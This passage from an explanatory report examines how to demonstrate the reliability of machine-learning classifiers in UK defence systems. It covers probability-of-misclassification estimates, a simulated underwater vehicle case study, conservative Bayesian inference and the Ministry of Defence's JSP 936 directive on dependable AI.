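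The upper bounds also don't match the column headed "variance". The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. For the Siemens problem, the column lists 0.000004, which would produce an upper bound of about 0.0088. The printed bound of 0.004899 fits only if the column contains standard deviations. The accepted manuscript of the journal paper by Dong and colleagues repeats these figures.

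Images have too many dimensions for anyone to test every cell. For the workshop paper, the researchers compressed two standard image datasets into 8 and 16 dimensions and tested only the most heavily used cells. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the estimated pmi was 3.7%, compared with a test error of 2.4%. On CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), it was 23.4%, compared with 8.5%. The 23,000 CIFAR10 cells took 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours if tested one after another. The journal version instead samples small regions around the data at random, which takes less computation but adds sampling error.

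Dong and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to cope with small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. It reduced the estimated pmi on both image datasets, but ordinary test error on CIFAR10 rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. Whether this trade-off makes a system safer depends on how often small disturbances occur in use.

Developers who want to reduce the pmi have to decide which errors to fix first. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that ordinary testing wastes effort on errors that are unrealistic or will rarely occur in use. Banks was not a co-author of that paper, but he co-wrote *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which describes a fuller method. The method starts from images that are common in use and likely to be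 fragile. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters images and keeps the most promising versions, then looks for small, natural-looking changes that cause errors. In the paper's experiments, the changes it found were less noticeable than those found by rival methods, and fixing the errors made the networks more robust overall.

### A simulated underwater vehicle

Dstl's project on underwater vehicles ran from 2020 to 2022. The University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project page describes a plan to demonstrate the method on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon. Dong and colleagues' published case study used a simulated BlueROV2. Its mission was to follow a route, recognise six kinds of object (such as pipes and oil barrels), keep a safe distance from them and dock in a cage.

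The team began with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to each flow of information in a system. For the flow from the object detector to the route planner, "wrong value" led the team to consider misclassification. Its possible consequences included erratic navigation, collision and a failed inspection.

They traced the events that could lead from a misclassification to the loss of a safe distance, and made this chain one branch of a fault tree. A fault tree uses AND and OR gates to show which combinations of small failures cause a large one. Given a tolerable probability for the large failure, engineers can work backwards to a target for each component. Suppose regulators tolerate one loss of safe distance in 10,000 encounters, and that this happens only when the classifier is wrong and a backup sonar also fails. If the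 sonar fails once in 100 encounters, independently of the classifier, then the classifier can be wrong once in 100 encounters.

Dong and colleagues proposed that the vehicle should be at least as safe as the human divers and remote operators who do the job now, but they could not set a numerical target because they lacked historical data on human performance. They urged manufacturers and operators to start collecting it. The study therefore demonstrates a way to derive a target and estimate the pmi, but it cannot show whether the classifier was good enough.

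The safety argument is also limited to whether the detector names an object correctly when the object first comes into view, and leaves location, timing and tracking for later work. Location appears to have been a weak point. The 2021 version reports mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 0.917 on test data when its box had to overlap the object's true position by 50%, but 0.573 when the required overlap was 75%. For the docking cage, the score at 75% overlap was only 0.337.

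### Objections to statistical safety claims

The model needs data that matches real use, but developers often collect equal numbers of common and rare cases so that a network learns both. An operational profile estimated from such data would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues reply that the profile can come from a separate dataset, which needs no labels. Engineers could use records from earlier missions or simulations, adjust them with expert knowledge, and update the profile during operation. This is a good answer for a vehicle that repeats a familiar inspection, but a weaker one for a new military system, which may have no comparable earlier missions.

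Conditions can also change after the assessment. Conservative Bayesian inference, as the 2020 framework uses it, assumes a fixed network and a constant operational profile, so a summer without failures is weak evidence of reliability in winter. The framework describes changes to the profile as a major challenge for any argument from field experience, and cites newer mathematics that allows conservatively for a changed profile or an updated system. The workshop paper also suggests software that detects sudden changes in the inputs. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, from the University of Waterloo, addresses the same problem and gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes that can degrade performance and lead to accidents.

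Another objection is that a network's errors may not be independent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a network that mislabels one will probably mislabel the next. Dong and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting only the frame in which an object first appears. For operating data more generally, the 2020 framework cites a belief that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but calls for further studies. The lane-keeping study by Shahbeigi and colleagues gives reason for caution, because the network needed higher accuracy once they allowed for errors that persist from frame to frame.

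The four-step model also assumes that the error in estimating one cell is independent of the errors in the others. Its developers admit that this is hard to justify and say they assumed it largely to keep the mathematics manageable. The assumption looks doubtful in the Siemens problem, because the bumps they used to estimate the operational profile had a width setting of 0.2, equal to 50 cells. If the estimate is too high in one cell, it is probably too high in neighbouring cells. The printed upper bound is less than 0.2% above the estimate, which is therefore probably too close even if the column of variances is only mislabelled.

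Zhao and colleagues consider probabilities a natural way to express the uncertainty in machine learning, though they acknowledge the controversy over using them for conventional software. Some engineers object because a fixed program always gives the same output for the same input. The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the inputs, since nobody knows which one will come next.

That reply explains what a pfd means, but small values remain very hard to demonstrate. An assessor with no prior confidence needs about 30,000 independent demands without a failure to be 95% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. For a landing detector, that means 30,000 landings in representative conditions. Prior confidence can reduce the number, but the claim then depends more on the judgement behind the prior.

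## How the proposals fit Ministry of Defence practice

Even a well-supported reliability estimate leaves some chance of an accident. In UK defence, duty holders decide whether to accept that risk, and they are personally accountable for risks to life in the activities they oversee. The Ministry of Defence set up this system after a 2009 report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave on the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing its 14 crew.

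In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe how duty holding works in the Royal Navy. Equipment authorities use a safety case to show that a ship or weapon is *safe to operate*, and the Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities make sure the crew can *operate safely*. The split is like that between a car's MOT certificate and its driver's licence. Commanding officers can accept minor departures from the rules for military gain, but larger risks go to a duty holder senior enough to accept them.

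This division works less well when the machine makes choices the crew used to make. Training authorities know how to examine people, but not how to validate a training dataset. Equipment authorities cannot apply their usual software certification to decisions they cannot predict. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third category, *safe to operate itself safely*, though this is a research proposal and not Ministry policy.

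### What JSP 936 requires

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (version 1.1, November 2024) is Part 1 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive. The directive distinguishes what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. In the cover note, the Ministry describes it as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

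The directive puts five principles into practice:

- *Human-centricity.* Teams assess the system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- *Responsibility.* Identified people stay accountable for what the system does and have clear means of controlling it.
- *Understanding.* Everyone who works with the system understands it well enough for their role.
- *Bias and harm mitigation.* Those in charge look for unintended bias and harm, and act to reduce them.
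- *Reliability.* Teams demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper assurance. Teams rate each use of AI for ethical risk. The rating determines who must approve that use, from managers within the organisation up to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, in exceptional cases, a minister.

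Teams must assess safety risks early and include the AI's particular dangers in the wider safety case. Where appropriate, they must also show compliance with defence standards 00-055 for software and 00-056 for whole systems. Security analysis must cover poisoned training data and misleading inputs as well as ordinary breaches. Quality checks must match the risk and maturity of the AI. The directive also forbids teams to use AI if the "assurance risk" is too high. This risk arises when vague requirements or unpredictable behaviour make the assurance unreliable.

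The Ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years. The known changes in 2025 and 2026 are to the directive's supporting material. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a report from the new senior officers. The Defence AI Centre has published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon sees as an important sign of how the Ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it. Part 2 of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but a training resource made with Dstl lists it as unavailable to the public, so a supplier without a Ministry contact has the requirements but lacks some of the guidance.

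### Comparing the directive with the papers

Banks's five main papers on machine learning all predate JSP 936. Agreement between the papers and the directive does not show that Banks shaped or endorses the policy. The directive does, however, take its four desired properties of data from a 2021 survey that his co-author Rob Ashmore wrote with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson.

| Subject | JSP 936 | The papers |
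|---|---|---|
| Data | Teams must record where data came from and keep training, test and verification data separate. Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. | Nine areas for reviewers to check |
| Requirements | Teams must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. | Training data treated as an abstract low-level requirement |
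| Testing | Tests must cover the intended operating conditions, their boundaries and realistic edge cases. Teams must also demonstrate safe behaviour outside those conditions. | An estimated error rate, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs |
| Safety case | The wider safety case must include risks specific to AI. | A numerical reliability claim with a stated level of confidence |
| Monitoring | Operators must monitor both performance and the environment at an appropriate rate. | Operating records that update confidence in the claim |

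The proposals and JSP 936 agree most closely on requirements. Both recognise that with machine learning, engineers often lose the trace between requirements and code at the low-level stage. JSP 936 also pairs the data with the training algorithm, which the nine checks leave out. The algorithm matters because the same data can produce different networks. The directive does not explain how a team should show that the pair meets the requirement. The team could use the nine checks for the data but would need another method for the algorithm.

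JSP 936's data rules can distort a reliability estimate because they allow for extra rare cases in the training data and call for edge cases in the verification data. Suppose a network mislabels 20% of foggy images and 0.5% of the rest. On a verification set that is 30% fog, it would be wrong 6.35% of the time. If only 5% of real images are foggy, its error rate in use would be about 1.5%. The team has to reweight the results or collect a second sample that reflects real use.

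The texts partly conflict on testing. The directive lists structural coverage of the model among the evidence that teams should provide, but Ashmore and Banks concluded that such coverage cannot serve the same purpose for neural networks as it does for ordinary code. Because the directive uses the word "should", a team could justify leaving coverage out. It could also report coverage as a measure of how varied its test data is, a use with better experimental support.

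The papers are most useful where the directive, JSP 936, sets a goal but leaves the method open. Teams must define performance targets and show, with confidence that matches the risk, that the system meets them. JSP 936 provides no scale of dependability and prescribes no statistical method. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to calculate that confidence, but a team could comply without it.

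Where AI replaces an existing system or a human, the directive allows the team to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This argument works only if someone has measured how well the existing system or human performs. Dong and colleagues lacked such data for their underwater vehicle.

PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow. They reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including deciding when evidence and argument are adequate. They regard the directive as a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

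The statistics also depend on monitoring. A run of 10,000 classifications without a recorded failure is good evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. If a drone's software wrongly classifies it as landed, another sensor or a person has to catch the mistake before it can be recorded. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive's monitoring rule has yet to become concrete contract terms. Without them, a supplier may have no duty to collect the records needed for the calculation.

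### Fielding a system before the evidence is complete

Zhao and colleagues describe existing practice as they see it. Developers make claims about a system, independent assessors check them, and monitoring after deployment continues to test them. If the evidence is insufficient, the system can still enter service, provided the operator holds the risk and restrictions on use minimise it. As confidence grows, the operator may relax the restrictions.

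For the drone-landing detector, the first restrictions might be daylight, dry strips and no people nearby. JSP 936 supports this approach by requiring measures that bound a system's behaviour. It suggests limits by place, time or function, partly because they make the risk easier to quantify. The directive gives less support to leaving the risk with one party. It makes the whole governance chain responsible for identifying who answers for each contribution to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. The developer keeps that duty even if an operator accepts the remaining risk.

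Certification before use appears to contradict this account, since it is meant to establish safety before anyone is exposed to risk. The conflict is smaller if restricting the system's use narrows the claim that needs evidence. JSP 936 defines the approved operating conditions as those in which the AI has already performed acceptably, so even the drone's first dry, daylight landings need evidence from trials. If that evidence is missing, the team has to treat the shortfall as a departure from the directive, and assess and manage the extra risk. A duty holder can accept such a risk for military gain, but calling the result certified would be misleading.

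Spayne and colleagues propose a similar sequence for the Navy. An autonomous system would first receive interim accreditation for a specific environment, then full accreditation after extensive and consistently safe use. The Navy could withdraw accreditation at any time. They were still testing the model through interviews when they published it, so their paper is not evidence that staged accreditation works.

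Both schemes are weakest at the decision to relax a restriction. Suppose the drone makes 3,000 dry, daylight landings without an error. If those landings were independent and representative, they would support 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such landings. They provide almost no evidence about wet strips. If the operator then allows wet landings, which make up a fifth of the total, and the detector fails on half of them, its overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 10. Each relaxation therefore needs evidence from the new conditions, such as supervised trials.

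The record is even less useful against an adversary, who can search for the rare input that causes an error and present it every time. A classifier that errs on 1 in 10,000 ordinary images could then be wrong in every encounter. JSP 936 calls the difference between civilian and military conditions the "military delta". When the Ministry buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system, teams must identify this difference and test for any drop in performance. Assurance must also cover foreseeable excursions beyond the intended conditions, including those an enemy causes. Neither the directive nor the papers provide a method for turning the results of simulated attacks into a probability.

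In war, commanders can also set restrictions aside for reasons unrelated to confidence. Spayne and colleagues note that commanding officers may immediately break the rules without consent from above if the breach is justifiable, and are accountable for it whatever the risk to life. A commander who needs the drone on a wet night may use it before the evidence is available. The safety case should therefore include what is known about performance outside the restrictions, even when the plan is never to operate there.

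### Other work from Dstl and its contractors

Dstl's 2021 guide to assuring AI gives another reason for starting small. The total danger depends on the risk from each system, how many are in use and for how long. A handful of vehicles on a short trial may need less assurance than thousands in service for years. The guide also treats training data as a partial expression of requirements, much as Banks and Ashmore did two years earlier. Dstl published the guide under its own name, and there is no evidence that Banks wrote any of it.

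A Dstl-funded project led by the consultancy Frazer-Nash was less optimistic than Banks and Ashmore. In *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) apply the same 4+1 principles, without naming Banks. They found difficulties even in identifying safety requirements and matching confidence to risk, the two principles that Banks and Ashmore had judged satisfactory. An autonomous system may meet situations that nobody listed, so engineers may have to work from partial specifications. They also found no machine-learning equivalent of the graded levels of rigour for ordinary software, so each project had to make its own argument about confidence.

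Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of safety case templates for Dstl. These cover requirements, hazard analysis, runtime monitors, a machine-learned sensor and later changes to the system. Banks is on the report's distribution list, so he was an intended recipient, but that does not mean he helped to write it.

The templates require analysts to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail. For example, analysts might claim that the landing detector fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings. A trial with five failures in 1,000 landings would be a *rebutting* defeater, because it suggests that the claim is false. Discovering that nearly all the test landings were on dry strips would be an *undercutting* defeater, because it weakens the evidence for the claim, though the claim might still be true. The analysts then have to answer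 the objection or change the claim.

Qualitative judgement of doubts is a useful check on a numerical safety case, because a precise result can distract attention from doubtful assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating the combined effect of several doubts as a research topic, and expect many teams to rely on qualitative judgement. Conservative Bayesian inference needs a number for the assessor's initial confidence, so a team that uses both methods must justify how it turns its qualitative judgement into that number.

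Outside Dstl, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK professional network, publishes guidance from its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG). The version by SASWG (2022) sets objectives at three levels: the individual computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform. One objective is that the architecture should tolerate inputs unlike those used in training. Users must provide evidence that they have met the objectives, but can choose how. The group did not yet regard the objectives as proven through use. Contributors to that version included Ashmore and Andrew Banks of the company LDRA, who is not Alec Banks. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps the same broad aim and leaves the details of certification to each industry.

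### Applying the methods to real vehicles

Engineers assuring a real vehicle have plenty of frameworks but few worked examples. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, describe a fast-moving defence demonstrator designed from digital models. They built the assurance case on those models and added SACE, a method from York for autonomous systems in complex environments. They struggled to find evidence that anyone had used either approach on a real system, particularly in defence, and had to work out much of the implementation themselves. The underwater case study by Dong and colleagues is of limited help because it was only a simulation.

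Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the Ministry and industry and found that most confused automated systems, which follow predefined rules, with autonomous ones. Automated systems can go through conventional software assurance, while autonomous ones need costly work on training data and monitoring. Their proposed process therefore includes an early decision on whether the job needs autonomy. JSP 936 similarly recommends that, when the risk is major or higher, teams record why they chose AI over existing technology.

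Some interviewees described developers of autonomous ships and cars who left out manual controls because they expected never to need them. The developers later had to add controls or abandon their trials.
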